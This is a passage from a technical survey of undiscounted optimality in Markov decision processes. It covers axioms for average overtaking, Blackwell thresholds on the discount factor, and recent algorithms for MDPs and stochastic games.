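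For a repeating stream u, the axioms determine which c makes (c, u) ~ u. Let u = (5, 1, 5, 1, …) and suppose that (c, u) ~ u. By stationarity, (c, c, u) ~ (c, u), so (c, c, u) ~ u. These two streams differ only in the first two periods, where one has c twice and the other has 5 and 1. Their totals over those periods must be equal, so 2c = 6 and c = 3, the average of 5 and 1.

Discounting gives the same compensation in the limit. An agent with discount factor β values the delayed stream at c + βv, where v is the value of u, so it is indifferent between the delayed stream and u when c = (1 − β)v. For a stationary policy in a finite MDP, this c tends to the gain as β approaches one.

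The principle is less convincing when rewards become ever rarer. For example, a stream with reward 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 otherwise, has an average reward of 0. The agent should therefore accept a one-step delay without compensation, even though the cumulative reward without the delay is higher by 1 at each of those steps and never lower. No stationary policy in a finite MDP produces such a stream.

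### From the axioms to average overtaking

Jonsson's first theorem assumes that an agent's preferences satisfy the five axioms. If a stationary policy is optimal for this agent, meaning at least as good as every other stationary policy from every starting state, then it is also average overtaking optimal among stationary policies. In a finite MDP, the policy is therefore bias optimal.

The proof turns a comparison of two streams into a question about delay. Let D = (D(1), D(2), D(3), …) be the sequence of u's cumulative leads over v. Each difference uₜ − vₜ is the change in the lead during that period, so

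u − v = D − (0, D).

If the leads are bounded, D is a stream the agent can rank. By additivity, u ≽ v exactly when D ≽ (0, D), that is, when the agent would not gain by delaying D for one period without compensation. It remains to show that D ≽ (0, D) implies an average lead of at least zero.

That step requires D to be regular. A sequence is regular if the average over any sufficiently long run of consecutive terms is close to its long-run average, wherever the run starts. Jonsson and Voorneveld give 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, … as a sequence that is not regular. Its average is 1/2, but it contains arbitrarily long runs of zeros. When two stationary policies in a finite MDP have equal gain, their leads settle into a repeating cycle, so D is regular.

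Now suppose that D ≽ (0, D) but the average of D is −1. Applying stationarity repeatedly gives D ≽ (0, 0, D), D ≽ (0, 0, 0, D) and so on, so D is at least as good as D delayed by N periods for every N. At any horizon beyond N, the total for D includes N final terms that the total for the delayed stream does not. If N is large, those terms add up to roughly −N, so the delayed stream is ahead by about N. By the truncation axiom, the delayed stream is then at least as good as D even after a small reward is subtracted from it, so by monotonicity the delayed stream itself is strictly better than D. This contradicts the earlier conclusion that D is at least as good as the delayed stream. The same argument works for any negative average.

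If the two policies have different gains, the lead of the higher-gain policy grows without limit. The truncation axiom and monotonicity then rank that policy strictly higher, as average overtaking does.

The theorem fails without stationarity. Jonsson considers an agent that satisfies the other four axioms but compares total rewards only at even horizons. In Denardo and Miller's example, where a payment of c compensates for a one-step delay, this agent accepts the delay for a payment of 0.01, although the stream averages 1. Jonsson also gives examples in which the theorem fails when monotonicity, anonymity or additivity is dropped, but could not find one for the truncation axiom, which may therefore be unnecessary.

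The theorem does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Overtaking satisfies all five axioms, but in the same example it does not rank the two actions when c is between 0 and 2. The result also depends on the definition of "optimal". Some growth economists call a plan optimal if no other plan is strictly better. Under that definition, both actions are optimal for every c between 0 and 2, including the one that average overtaking ranks lower.

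### Two ways to complete the ranking

To get a full ranking, Jonsson adds two more axioms. The agent must be able to compare any two streams that stationary policies produce, and its preferences must be continuous. Continuity here means that if u with an extra ε in the first period is at least as good as v for every ε > 0, then u is at least as good as v.

An agent whose preferences satisfy all seven axioms ranks the streams of stationary policies exactly as average overtaking does. If average overtaking ranks u strictly above v, the first theorem's argument rules out v ≽ u, and since the agent can compare the two, u ≻ v. If u and v are equal under average overtaking, adding any ε > 0 to either one makes it strictly better, and continuity then gives u ~ v.

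Continuity excludes von Weizsäcker's strict version of overtaking, which satisfies the first five axioms. This criterion prefers (1, 0, 0, …) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …) because the first stream has the larger total at every horizon, although the difference shrinks to zero. Adding any positive amount to the second stream reverses the preference.

Jonsson concedes adopting these two axioms out of necessity, not for any normative or economic reason. A second characterisation avoids them and uses only monotonicity, additivity and the compensation principle. By the compensation principle, D is as good as (D̄, D), where D̄ is the average lead. By monotonicity, (D̄, D) ≽ (0, D) exactly when D̄ is at least zero. So u ≽ v exactly when the average lead is at least zero, which is the average overtaking criterion.

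This covers streams with equal averages. If ū exceeds v̄, let z be u with ū − v̄ subtracted from every reward after the first T. The streams z and v then have the same average, and if T is large enough, z is never behind v from period T onwards. So z ≽ v, and since u ≻ z by monotonicity, u ≻ v. (The published proof does not define the amount subtracted, and its last inequality compares u with z where it should compare z with v.)

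This shorter list omits anonymity because the compensation principle implies it. A single reward followed by zeros has an average of 0, so the agent loses nothing by delaying it any number of times.

An agent who accepts either set of axioms has an optimal stationary policy in every finite MDP, because a bias-optimal policy always exists. Jonsson partly extends the result to policies that change over time and to models of any size. The extension assumes that the upper limit of a stream's running average is at least enough to compensate for delaying the stream by one period. Under this version of the principle, with monotonicity and additivity, every average overtaking optimal policy is optimal for the agent. The converse fails in infinite models. Jonsson could not determine whether the first theorem holds in finite MDPs when the agent compares all policies, not just stationary ones.

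### Impartiality and the Blackwell tie-breaker

Each criterion also defines a ranking of streams, which we can check against the axioms. For Blackwell optimality, u ≽ v means that the discounted value of u is at least that of v for every β close enough to 1.

| Ranking | Monotone | Anonymous | Truncation | Stationary | Additive | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting at a fixed β | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
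| Average reward | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Overtaking | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Average overtaking | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0-discount | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Blackwell | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |

Average reward satisfies the compensation principle only because it accepts any payment at all for a delay.

Blackwell optimality fails anonymity because it ranks (1, 0, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, …), as the first stream's discounted value is higher by 1 − β. Koopmans defined impatience as a strict preference for having the larger of two rewards first. By that definition, a Blackwell-optimal agent is impatient, but a 0-discount-optimal agent is not, because the difference of 1 − β goes to zero as β approaches 1.

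The Blackwell ranking also fails the truncation axiom, as the streams (0, 0, 4, 0, 0, …) and (2, 1, 1/2, 1/4, …) show. From the third period on, the first stream's running total is 4 and the second's is less than 4, so the first ranks higher in every long truncation. But both infinite totals are 4, and most of the second stream's reward comes earlier, so the second has the higher discounted value at every β below one.

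This impatience never outweighs a difference in bias. A Blackwell-optimal agent would wait a thousand steps for a reward of 1.001 instead of taking 1 now, since the later reward is worth more once β is above about 0.999999. The delay affects its choice only when the two rewards are equal. A Blackwell-optimal policy is therefore also optimal under average overtaking.

A single decision maker has good reason to use Blackwell optimality as a tie-breaker. A policy that collects equal rewards sooner is safer if the process has even a tiny chance of stopping at each step, for example because the machine's owner might sell the business or die.

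The case is weaker when the periods are generations. If a benefit could go to either of two generations and is equally large for both, the Blackwell criterion always gives it to the earlier one. The total is the same either way, but the rule systematically favours people for being born earlier, which anonymity was supposed to prevent. An impartial planner could toss a coin instead. Jonsson's seven axioms rule out any tie-breaker, because they require indifference whenever options tie under average overtaking.

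Some economists want a stronger form of anonymity that also allows infinitely many swaps, so that (1, 0, 1, 0, …) ~ (0, 1, 0, 1, …). Jonsson and Voorneveld explain that this conflicts with the other axioms. The second stream is the first one delayed by a period with no compensation. If that delay made no difference, stationarity would imply that a second delay made none either, so (1, 0, 1, 0, …) would be as good as (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …). But the first stream is higher in the first period and equal in all the others, so monotonicity ranks it strictly higher. Under the compensation principle, a payoff of 1/2 in the first period would make up for the single delay.

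Average reward satisfies the stronger anonymity in this example but violates monotonicity. It also has its own axiomatic foundations. For example, Nakamura (2025), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, characterises it as an impartial utilitarian rule for streams that have a long-run average, and derives what the same axioms imply for all bounded streams.

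### Why the agent need not compare every stream

Jonsson requires comparability only for the streams of stationary policies. No ranking that can be described explicitly could meet this requirement for all streams. Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, proved that a monotone and anonymous ranking of all streams of 0s and 1s is either incomplete or impossible to describe explicitly. The proof assumes only a weak form of monotonicity, which requires a strict preference for an improvement only when it affects infinitely many periods.

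The argument uses pairs of streams that switch between 0 and 1 on opposite schedules. Any infinite list of switching dates defines such a pair. With the list 1, 3, 6, 10, …, the first stream pays 1 in periods 1–2, 6–9 and so on, and the second pays 1 in periods 3–5, 10–14 and so on. Suppose the ranking places the second stream above the first. After the date 1 is deleted from the list, the new first stream is the old second one, and the new second stream is the old first one without its opening block of 1s. The ranking must therefore place the new first stream above the new second one.

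If the ranking instead places the first stream at least as high as the second, Lauwers shows that deleting other dates makes the second one better. So every infinite list of dates contains some infinite sublists for which the second stream ranks higher and others for which it does not. The lists for which the second stream ranks higher form a non-Ramsey set. Adrian Mathias showed in 1977 that proving such a set exists requires the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many selections without a rule for making them. *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2019) places Lauwers's result among several that link fair and monotone rankings to sets of this kind.

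With the axiom of choice, complete rankings exist. Lauwers describes one that compares totals at every horizon and decides by a family of "large" sets of horizons, called an ultrafilter. Of any set of horizons and its complement, exactly one is large, and u is at least as good as v if u's total is at least as high as v's on a large set. Either the set of even horizons or the set of odd ones is therefore large, but the axioms of monotonicity and anonymity don't determine which. If the even set is large, the agent accepts a payment of 0.01 for a delay in the example from Denardo and Miller, just like the agent that looks only at even horizons. This ranking also violates stationarity, since adding a common first reward shifts every lead by one horizon, from even to odd or from odd to even. Requiring completeness on all streams would therefore make some comparisons arbitrary, even if someone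 could specify the ranking.

The problem does not arise for stationary policies in a finite MDP, because their streams are orderly. Average overtaking compares any two of these streams by an explicit formula. The forum post *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics* omits the restriction to stationary policies and describes the result as covering any two sequences that come from finitely many options at each step. This is too broad, because policies that change over time can produce every stream of 0s and 1s even in a one-state process.

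### One axiom for discounted and undiscounted rewards

Jonsson's agent already has numerical rewards. A related question is when preferences can be expressed as rewards. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions under which this is true.

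They start from preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories of observations and actions. Four of their axioms are the standard ones of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which make an agent act as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, concerns what happens when the same step t comes before two histories A and B. The agent must be indifferent between two lotteries:

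- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and B otherwise
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and A otherwise.

Here γ is a number from 0 to 1 that may depend on the step t. Under the axiom, putting t in front of both histories multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ. If γ = 1, the lotteries are fair coin tosses, and the agent doesn't care which history the extra step delays.

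Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy the five axioms exactly when there is a reward r(t) for each step such that

utility of t followed by h = r(t) + γ(t) × utility of h,

for every history h. They also formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean. A constant γ below one gives ordinary discounting, and γ = 1 gives undiscounted totals, so the agent's attitude to delay determines which kind of problem it faces.

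A process that never ends requires a further assumption. Bowling and colleagues rank one policy at least as high as another if its expected total reward is at least as high at every horizon from some point on. With γ = 1, this is von Weizsäcker's version of overtaking. Any optimal policy under this criterion is also bias optimal, so the criterion can distinguish between policies with the same average reward, but it leaves the same pairs of policies unranked as overtaking does.

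That gap comes from the rule for infinite horizons, not from the indifference axiom. Bowling and colleagues describe this rule as only one simple option. Averaging the difference in expected totals over horizons would give average overtaking instead. This averaging is meaningful because the differences between utilities convey more than the order of the histories.

Blackwell optimality is harder to accommodate because it violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of continuity. An agent might have to choose between a certain reward of 1 tomorrow and a gamble that gives 1 today with probability p and nothing otherwise. For any p below 1, the certain reward is better once β exceeds p. At p = 1, the reward today is better. Continuity requires some p at which the agent is indifferent. No such p exists, so no single numerical utility can represent the Blackwell ranking. Bowling and colleagues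 mention that Melvin Hausner dropped continuity in 1953 and obtained utilities with several components. Veinott's lists of coefficients, compared in dictionary order, are utilities of this kind.

Pitis objects to starting from preferences over histories. People often judge what happened partly by what might have happened instead, so their preferences over histories may not satisfy the independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third option cannot change their order. Pitis therefore starts from preferences over a state together with a plan for the future, and requires the agent's preferences today about tomorrow's choices to match those it will have tomorrow. This also leads to a reward plus a discounted future value. But Pitis proves that if several people's objectives have different discount factors, no combined preference can satisfy this requirement and the other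 axioms unless rewards can depend on the past. This problem does not arise if everyone uses the same discount factor.

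## How close to one the discount factor must be: bounds and algorithms, 2009 to 2026

The obvious way to find a Blackwell-optimal policy is to solve the discounted problem with a discount factor close to one. Blackwell's theorem doesn't establish how close it must be. A discount factor of 0.8 is enough in Howard's taxi problem, but 0.9999 is too low in some other problems of similar size.

### Where a policy becomes optimal for good

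The natural cut-off is the discount factor β from which a Blackwell-optimal policy stays discount optimal as β rises to one. All Blackwell-optimal policies have the same cut-off because, as Grand-Clément and Petrik point out, the policies' values are ratios of polynomials in β that agree at every β near one, and therefore at every β.

Unfortunately, solving the problem above this cut-off can still give the wrong policy. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, an agent chooses once between three reward streams:

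A: 1, 0, 0, 0, …
B: 0, 6, −8, 0, …
C: 0, 8/3, −16/9, 0, …

A is always worth 1. B is worth 6β − 8β², which is more than 1 only when β is between 1/4 and 1/2. C is worth 1 − (16/9)(β − 3/4)², so it ties with A at β = 3/4 and is worse everywhere else. A is the only Blackwell-optimal choice, and it is optimal at every β from 1/2 up. But someone who solves the problem at β = 3/4 may get C, which is worth only 8/9 without discounting.

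The Blackwell threshold is the smallest discount factor above which every discount-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. Here it is 3/4, not 1/2.

The difference between the two numbers matters only at isolated points, because a policy that tied with a Blackwell-optimal one at infinitely many β would also be Blackwell optimal. An exact solver could return the wrong policy only at β = 3/4, but an approximate solver can do so on either side of it, since C is still within 0.0002 of A at β = 0.76.

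Raising β step by step and stopping once the optimal policy no longer changes is unsafe, because a policy that is optimal at every β tried so far may not be optimal at a larger one. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that a Blackwell-optimal policy can be optimal on any number of separate intervals, placed anywhere below one, even when there are only two policies. They choose the rewards along a path so that the difference in value between the two policies is a polynomial in β with the desired roots.

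### Keeping roots away from one

A bound on the threshold must depend on more than the number of states. In the earlier choice between 3, 1, 1, … and 0, 2, 2, …, for example, raising the 3 moves the threshold as close to one as desired. The bounds therefore assume a model with N states, integer rewards between −W and W, and transition probabilities that are all multiples of 1/M. Fractional rewards can be scaled to integers, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

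Two policies have equal value at the threshold, so it is a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients. In the example, the second stream is worth (1 − 3ρ)/ρ more than the first at interest rate ρ, so the polynomial is 1 − 3ρ, whose root is ρ = 1/3.

Such a polynomial can have a positive root very close to zero only if some of its coefficients are large. Suppose that every coefficient has absolute value at most H and that 0 < ρ < 1/(2H). After dividing out any power of ρ, the constant term is a nonzero integer, so its absolute value is at least 1. The other terms add up to less than H(ρ + ρ² + …) in absolute value, which is less than 1, so they can't cancel it. Every positive root is therefore at least 1/(2H). This is a version of a bound by Augustin-Louis Cauchy. For 1 − 3ρ, the bound is 1/6 and the root is 1/3.

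Andersson and Miltersen applied Cauchy's bound to games in *The Complexity of Solving Stochastic Games on Graphs* (2009). They wanted to turn average-reward games into discounted games, which only required a discount factor with a manageable number of digits, so they did not look for the best bound.

In 2023, Grand-Clément and Petrik gave a bound on the discount factor that holds for all finite MDPs. Earlier reductions from average reward to discounting relied on extra assumptions, such as that every transition probability is positive or that the model is unichain, which is NP-hard to check. The 2023 proof uses a theorem of Siegfried Rump that gives a lower bound on the distance between any two distinct roots of a polynomial. This is more than the problem needs, since only the distance from one to the other roots matters, and the resulting bound is very weak.

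In *Thresholds for Sensitive Optimality and Blackwell Optimality in Stochastic Games*, Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025) replaced Rump's theorem with results about the distance of polynomial roots from one and estimated the polynomials' coefficients more carefully. Their bounds also hold for games where players take turns.

### Changing one state at a time

In October 2026 Xavier Allamigeon and three colleagues improved the bound again in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*. Their proof compares only adjacent policies, which differ in a single state, whereas earlier proofs compared every pair of policies.

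To see why this is enough, we can start at the threshold discount factor, where a Blackwell-optimal policy ties with one that is not Blackwell optimal. We can turn the first policy into the second by changing the action in one state at a time. Every policy along the way is discount optimal at the threshold, because its action in each state attains the maximum. At some step the policy stops being Blackwell optimal. The policies just before and after that step are adjacent, and they tie at the threshold but not at every β.

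Allamigeon and colleagues use this argument for n-discount optimality. In their separate proof for the Blackwell threshold, they consider discount factors just below the threshold and miss isolated ties like the one at 3/4. The argument above covers those ties too, so the result holds.

Adjacent policies, which differ in only one state s, are easier to compare. Starting from s, the difference in their values is the one-step advantage of the new action multiplied by the expected discounted number of visits to s. That number is positive, so the sign of the advantage determines which policy is better. The advantage depends on the values of only one policy, so its denominator contains only one determinant, which reduces the degree of the polynomial from 2N − 1 to N − 1.

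The other improvement is to work in ρ from the start. A polynomial in β has to be rewritten around β = 1 before Cauchy's bound applies, which can make its coefficients much larger. In ρ, the determinant is that of ρI + I − P, and each of its coefficients is a sum over forests. A forest is a choice of at most one outgoing transition from each state, with no cycles, and it contributes the product of its transition probabilities to the sum. No term is negative, so bounding a coefficient mostly means counting forests.

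The result is that the threshold, as an interest rate, satisfies

ρ ≥ 1 / (4W · Mᴺ⁻¹ · C(N + 1, ⌊(N + 1)/2⌋)),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b objects out of a, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With five states, probabilities in tenths and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, the denominator is 4 × 10,000 × 20 = 800,000. Any policy that is discount optimal at a β above 800,000/800,001, or about 0.99999875, is therefore Blackwell optimal.

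Here is what the successive bounds give for this five-state case.

| Bound | Degree of the polynomials | Guaranteed distance of the threshold from one |
|---|---|---|
| Andersson and Miltersen, 2009 | 9 | about 10⁻⁵⁸ |
| Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023 | 9 | below 10⁻¹³⁰ |
| Gaubert and colleagues, 2025 | 9 | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Allamigeon and colleagues, 2026 | 4 | about 10⁻⁶ |

Even the best of these bounds can put the discount factor much closer to one than a particular problem requires. The taxi problem has three states, probabilities in sixteenths, and rewards in quarters, which become integers up to 64 when multiplied by 4. The formula gives 1/393,216, which corresponds to a β of about 0.999997, while the true threshold is about 0.79.

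### A rare loss at the end of a chain

The bound is close to tight in the worst case, though. Allamigeon and colleagues give an example in which the threshold is exponentially close to one. Here is how it works with five states, M = 10 and W = 1.

In the first of five states in a chain, the agent can rest or work. Resting gives a reward of 0 and keeps the agent in the first state. Working gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the second state with probability 1/10; otherwise the agent stays in the first. From the second, third and fourth states, the agent moves to the next state with probability 1/10 and otherwise returns to the first. Once in the fifth state, the agent stays there and receives a reward of −1 at every step.

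A single day's work leads straight to the last state with probability 1/10,000. At β = 0.999 the endless cost is worth about 1,000, so this risk reduces the value of the day's work by only about 0.1, and the agent works. Working stops being worthwhile only when

10,000 · ρ(1 + ρ)³ < 1,

which means ρ below about 1/10,003, or β above about 0.9999.

With N states and a reward of 2W − 1 for working, the same calculation shows that the threshold interest rate is at most 1/((2W − 1)Mᴺ⁻¹). The general bound has the same factor Mᴺ⁻¹, so the gap between the two bounds comes mainly from the binomial coefficient, which grows roughly like 2ᴺ. For five states, the worst-case threshold is between 1/800,000 and 1/10,003.

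The policies in this example differ in gain. An agent that always works eventually reaches the last state, so its gain is −1, while resting has a gain of 0. Someone who solves a discounted problem only to find the best average reward therefore needs a discount factor just as close to one.

The example depends on a state that the process never leaves. According to Gaubert and colleagues, Marianne Akian and Stéphane Gaubert showed in 2013 that if the time to return to some fixed state is bounded by T, a discount factor of 1 − 1/T is enough for average reward. Many queues and maintenance problems have a state with a bounded return time.

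### Models without randomness

In a deterministic model, M is 1, so the chain has no rare event at its end and the example is almost uninformative. A deterministic problem needs a different source of delay to be hard.

Hard problems can be built from polynomials. Suppose the agent can either stay put for zero reward or go round a loop that gives integer rewards c₀, c₁, …, cₕ in order. At discount factor β, the loop is better than staying exactly when c₀ + c₁β + … + cₕβʰ is positive. The threshold is then the largest root of this polynomial below one, so finding a hard problem means finding a polynomial with small integer coefficients and a root just below one.

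For example, consider a loop of 15 states that pays

−1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.

The rewards add up to zero, so the loop has the same gain as staying put. The loop is better at β = 0.95 and worse at β = 0.97, with the switch at about 0.963, even though no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value.

When W is fixed, Allamigeon and colleagues show that 1/ρ at the threshold is at most exp(c√N log N) for some constant c. They also construct problems, for infinitely many N, where it exceeds exp(c′(N log N)^(1/3)) for another constant c′. Both bounds grow faster than any power of N and slower than 2ᴺ, and the true worst case could lie anywhere between them. Closing the gap probably requires progress on the old question of how many times a polynomial with small coefficients can vanish at 1.

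Gaubert and colleagues had already reached the √N log N bound in two ways, one of which uses the Mahler measure of a polynomial. This is the size of the leading coefficient multiplied by the sizes of all the roots outside the unit circle. A theorem by Artūras Dubickas shows that roots cannot be too close to one when this measure is small. Gaubert and colleagues relied on the theorem's published statement, which left out the condition that the measure be small enough. Allamigeon and colleagues restored the condition and repaired the proofs. The bound for deterministic transitions and fixed W still holds, but for random transitions the repaired bound is always weaker than the one from Cauchy.

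### How many orders are enough

The other derivation of the √N log N bound uses Veinott's hierarchy. If two policies tie on the gain, the bias and several later coefficients, the polynomial that compares them vanishes to a high order at β = 1. The earlier streams that differ in value by (1 − β)³, for instance, have reward differences as large as 3. If the differences are no larger than 1, a tie of the same order requires more steps. The product (1 − β)(1 − β²)(1 − β⁴) has only coefficients of 1 and −1, but it covers eight steps instead of four.

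Peter Borwein, Tamás Erdélyi and Géza Kós proved in 1999 that a nonzero polynomial of degree N with integer coefficients up to H can vanish at 1 only to an order of about √(N(1 + log H)). Allamigeon and colleagues apply this bound to the polynomial that compares two adjacent policies, which in deterministic models has degree at most N and coefficients up to 8W. They conclude that a policy is Blackwell optimal if it is n-discount optimal for some n of the order of √(N(1 + log W)). For fixed W, quadrupling the number of states roughly doubles this bound. The result does not specify the constant, so it gives no value of n for a particular model.

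The argument gives nothing new when transitions are random, because the coefficients can then be as large as Mᴺ, so log H and the number of orders are both roughly proportional to N.

Someone who needs only n-discount optimality can use a lower discount factor. The threshold for order n is the smallest discount factor above which every discount-optimal policy is n-discount optimal. In deterministic models, Allamigeon and colleagues show that 1/ρ at this threshold is at most 4W · C(N + 1, n + 4). Once n + 4 reaches the middle of the range, the Blackwell bound applies instead. For 20 states and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, this gives the following values.

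| Standard | Upper bound on 1/ρ at the threshold |
|---|---|
| Gain optimality (n = −1) | 5,320 |
| Bias optimality (n = 0) | 23,940 |
| 1-discount optimality | 81,396 |
| 2-discount optimality | 217,056 |
| Blackwell optimality | 1,410,864 |

For gain alone, Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson had found a bound of 8WN³ in 1996, which is 64,000 here.

With random transitions, the factor Mᴺ⁻¹ remains at every order, so weakening the optimality criterion lowers the bound much less. In a unichain model with 20 states and transition probabilities in multiples of 0.1, going from Blackwell optimality to gain optimality reduces the bound on 1/ρ from about 10²⁵ to about 5 × 10²². The chain example shows that this is not just a weakness of the proof. Gaubert and colleagues had covered random transitions only in the unichain case. The 2026 bound also covers multichain models, where it depends on how many recurrent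 classes the process can reach after a change in one state.

### Solving a single discounted problem

Picking any β above a bound on the threshold and solving the discounted problem is a simple algorithm. Whether it is practical depends on the solver.

Value iteration repeats the replacement step from the proof that discounted problems have optimal policies, and each pass multiplies the error by at most β. At β = 800,000/800,001, it can take about 1.8 million passes to gain one decimal digit of accuracy. For 20 states with probabilities in tenths, it would take too long to be practical.

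Linear programming avoids the problem. It finds the numbers v(s) with the smallest sum that satisfy

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + β E[v(s′)]

for every state s and action a, and these numbers are the optimal values. Interior-point methods solve such a program in a time that depends on how many digits it takes to write β down, not on how large 1/(1 − β) is. The number of digits grows only in proportion to N log M + log W. Grand-Clément and Petrik conclude that Blackwell-optimal policies of MDPs can be computed in polynomial time. Their older bound, weak as it is, was already enough for this, because even 10⁻¹³³ takes only 133 digits to write. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic, with about 16 digits, is not enough for larger models.

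Michael O'Sullivan and Veinott had already given a polynomial method in 2017. It solves the nested equations of the hierarchy one order at a time with 3(N + 1) linear programs. Grand-Clément and Petrik argue that this method is hard to implement and say they know of no available code, while good solvers for discounted problems are common.

The reduction also works for robust MDPs with an sa-rectangular uncertainty set that has finitely many corners. No one knows how to write these robust MDPs as linear programs, so the older methods do not apply. Value iteration and policy iteration still solve the discounted version, and Grand-Clément and Petrik used this to obtain the first algorithms for robust Blackwell-optimal policies, though without a polynomial bound on the running time.

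### Computing with functions instead of numbers

An algorithm can also compare the values as ratios of polynomials, without using the threshold. Hordijk and colleagues did this for linear programming in 1985, and Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan returned to the approach in *Efficient computation of Blackwell optimal policies using rational functions* (2025).

In the example with the chain, the advantage of working for one day and resting ever after is

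1 − 1/(10,000 · ρ(1 + ρ)³).

As ρ tends to zero this goes to minus infinity, so resting is Blackwell optimal. The calculation never needs the number 10,003.

Any algorithm that makes finitely many comparisons takes the same steps when its values are functions of β as when they are numbers computed at some β close enough to one. So if a bound on its number of steps holds for all β, it also holds for finding a Blackwell optimal policy. However, each value is then a list of up to about 2N coefficients instead of a single number.

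### Howard's policy iteration can be exponentially slow

Howard's policy iteration is the most popular candidate for such an algorithm. At a fixed discount factor it takes a polynomial number of iterations, but the known upper bound grows as β approaches one. John Fearnley showed in 2010 that it can take exponentially many iterations for average reward, and Romain Hollanders and colleagues showed the same for discounted reward in 2012. Both constructions need random transitions.

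The method looked much better for deterministic MDPs. Thomas Dueholm Hansen conjectured in 2012 that the number of rounds never exceeds the number of state-action pairs. Asadi, Chatterjee and de Raaij (2025), in *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, found models with small rewards that take a number of rounds roughly proportional to the input length. In these models the algorithm finds better and better loops one at a time. Between loops, it wastes rounds lengthening a path of high-reward steps, which it abandons when a better loop appears. One model with 20 states and 155 state-action pairs takes 82 rounds, which is still consistent with the conjecture.

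*Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, September 2026) proved that policy iteration can take exponentially many steps on deterministic MDPs. Zhong and Ye built MDPs in which policy iteration counts in binary. The current policy's actions in some states encode the bits of a number. Rewards in other states are arranged so that switching a bit from 0 to 1 looks like an improvement only once all the lower bits are 1, and the lower bits then go back to 0. Each bit takes 118 states, with at most two actions in each. A 100-bit counter therefore needs about 11,800 states, and policy iteration goes through roughly 2¹⁰⁰ policies before it finds the optimal one.

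The discount factor in this construction is within 4⁻ᴺ of one, which is above the Blackwell threshold according to the bounds for deterministic models. Someone looking for a Blackwell-optimal policy would therefore solve a problem like this one.

Zhong and Ye also give an average-reward example, with at most four actions per state, that takes exponentially many rounds. For average reward, the number of rounds is polynomial if the size of the rewards is bounded by a power of N. But discounted problems can take more rounds than any power of N even with rewards from 0 to 88.

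Switching one state at a time avoids this problem. Howard's method simultaneously switches every state that can improve, ignoring how the switches affect one another. Dantzig's rule, which comes from the simplex method of linear programming, switches only the state with the largest advantage and then recomputes the values. Ian Post and Yinyu Ye proved in 2015 that on deterministic MDPs this takes a polynomial number of steps, with a bound that does not depend on β. The same bound therefore holds when the method runs above the Blackwell threshold or with functions in place of numbers.

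Howard's method can still be useful. Asadi and colleagues cite experiments in which it did well against its competitors, and the counter is a very artificial MDP. But no general polynomial guarantee for the method is possible, even without randomness.

### Games in which players move in turn

The threshold bounds of Gaubert and of Allamigeon also apply to two-player games. Fixing one player's strategy leaves the other with an MDP that has the same N, M and W, so a bound for all such MDPs is also a bound for the game. Solving the discounted game is the difficult part, because the linear program for an MDP requires every inequality to point the same way, and this fails when one player maximises and the other minimises.

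The number of rounds of policy iteration for discounted games grows like 1/(1 − β), which is exponential at the threshold. Gaubert and colleagues note that the version that compares Laurent coefficients is also exponential on an example by Oliver Friedmann, even in deterministic games. In March 2026, Ohlmann wrote in *A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games* that there was still no known deterministic algorithm with subexponential running time for deterministic games with average reward.

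That changed within months, when an OpenAI preprint gave a quasipolynomial-time algorithm for these games, meaning that the exponent in the running time grows only like a power of the logarithm of the input size. The reference list of *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (2026) dates the preprint to 25 September.

In October, Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, reached the same kind of bound for games with random transitions. Their algorithm keeps a box that contains the optimal values of the discounted game and cuts each side by an eighth in every round, instead of using value iteration. Its running time depends on the logarithm of 1/(1 − β), so the discount factor can be set above the Blackwell threshold without making the running time too long. Once the discounted values are known exactly, any action that attains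 the maximum or minimum in a state is optimal there. Together with the threshold bounds, this gives Blackwell-optimal strategies in quasipolynomial time.

The question is now closed for deterministic games. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) used the Blackwell threshold to get a polynomial running time when small random noise is added to the rewards. In November, *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) removed the need for noise. Its algorithm keeps a strategy for each player and calculates what each strategy guarantees against the best reply. Each round at least halves the largest gap between the two guarantees, and the number of operations is polynomial whatever β is. Running the algorithm with β above the threshold therefore gives Blackwell-optimal strategies in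 polynomial time. Allamigeon and colleagues had listed this problem as open for turn-based games in general a month earlier.

Lu and colleagues can also handle a fixed number k of random positions, by replacing them one at a time with an end state and searching for the value it should have. The exponent in the running time roughly doubles with each random position, so the method is polynomial for any fixed k but not when k grows with the game. No polynomial algorithm is known for turn-based games with an arbitrary number of random positions, for either average reward or Blackwell optimality. Randomness does not cause this difficulty in an MDP, where one player makes all the decisions.

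## Learning such policies from data, 1996 to 2026

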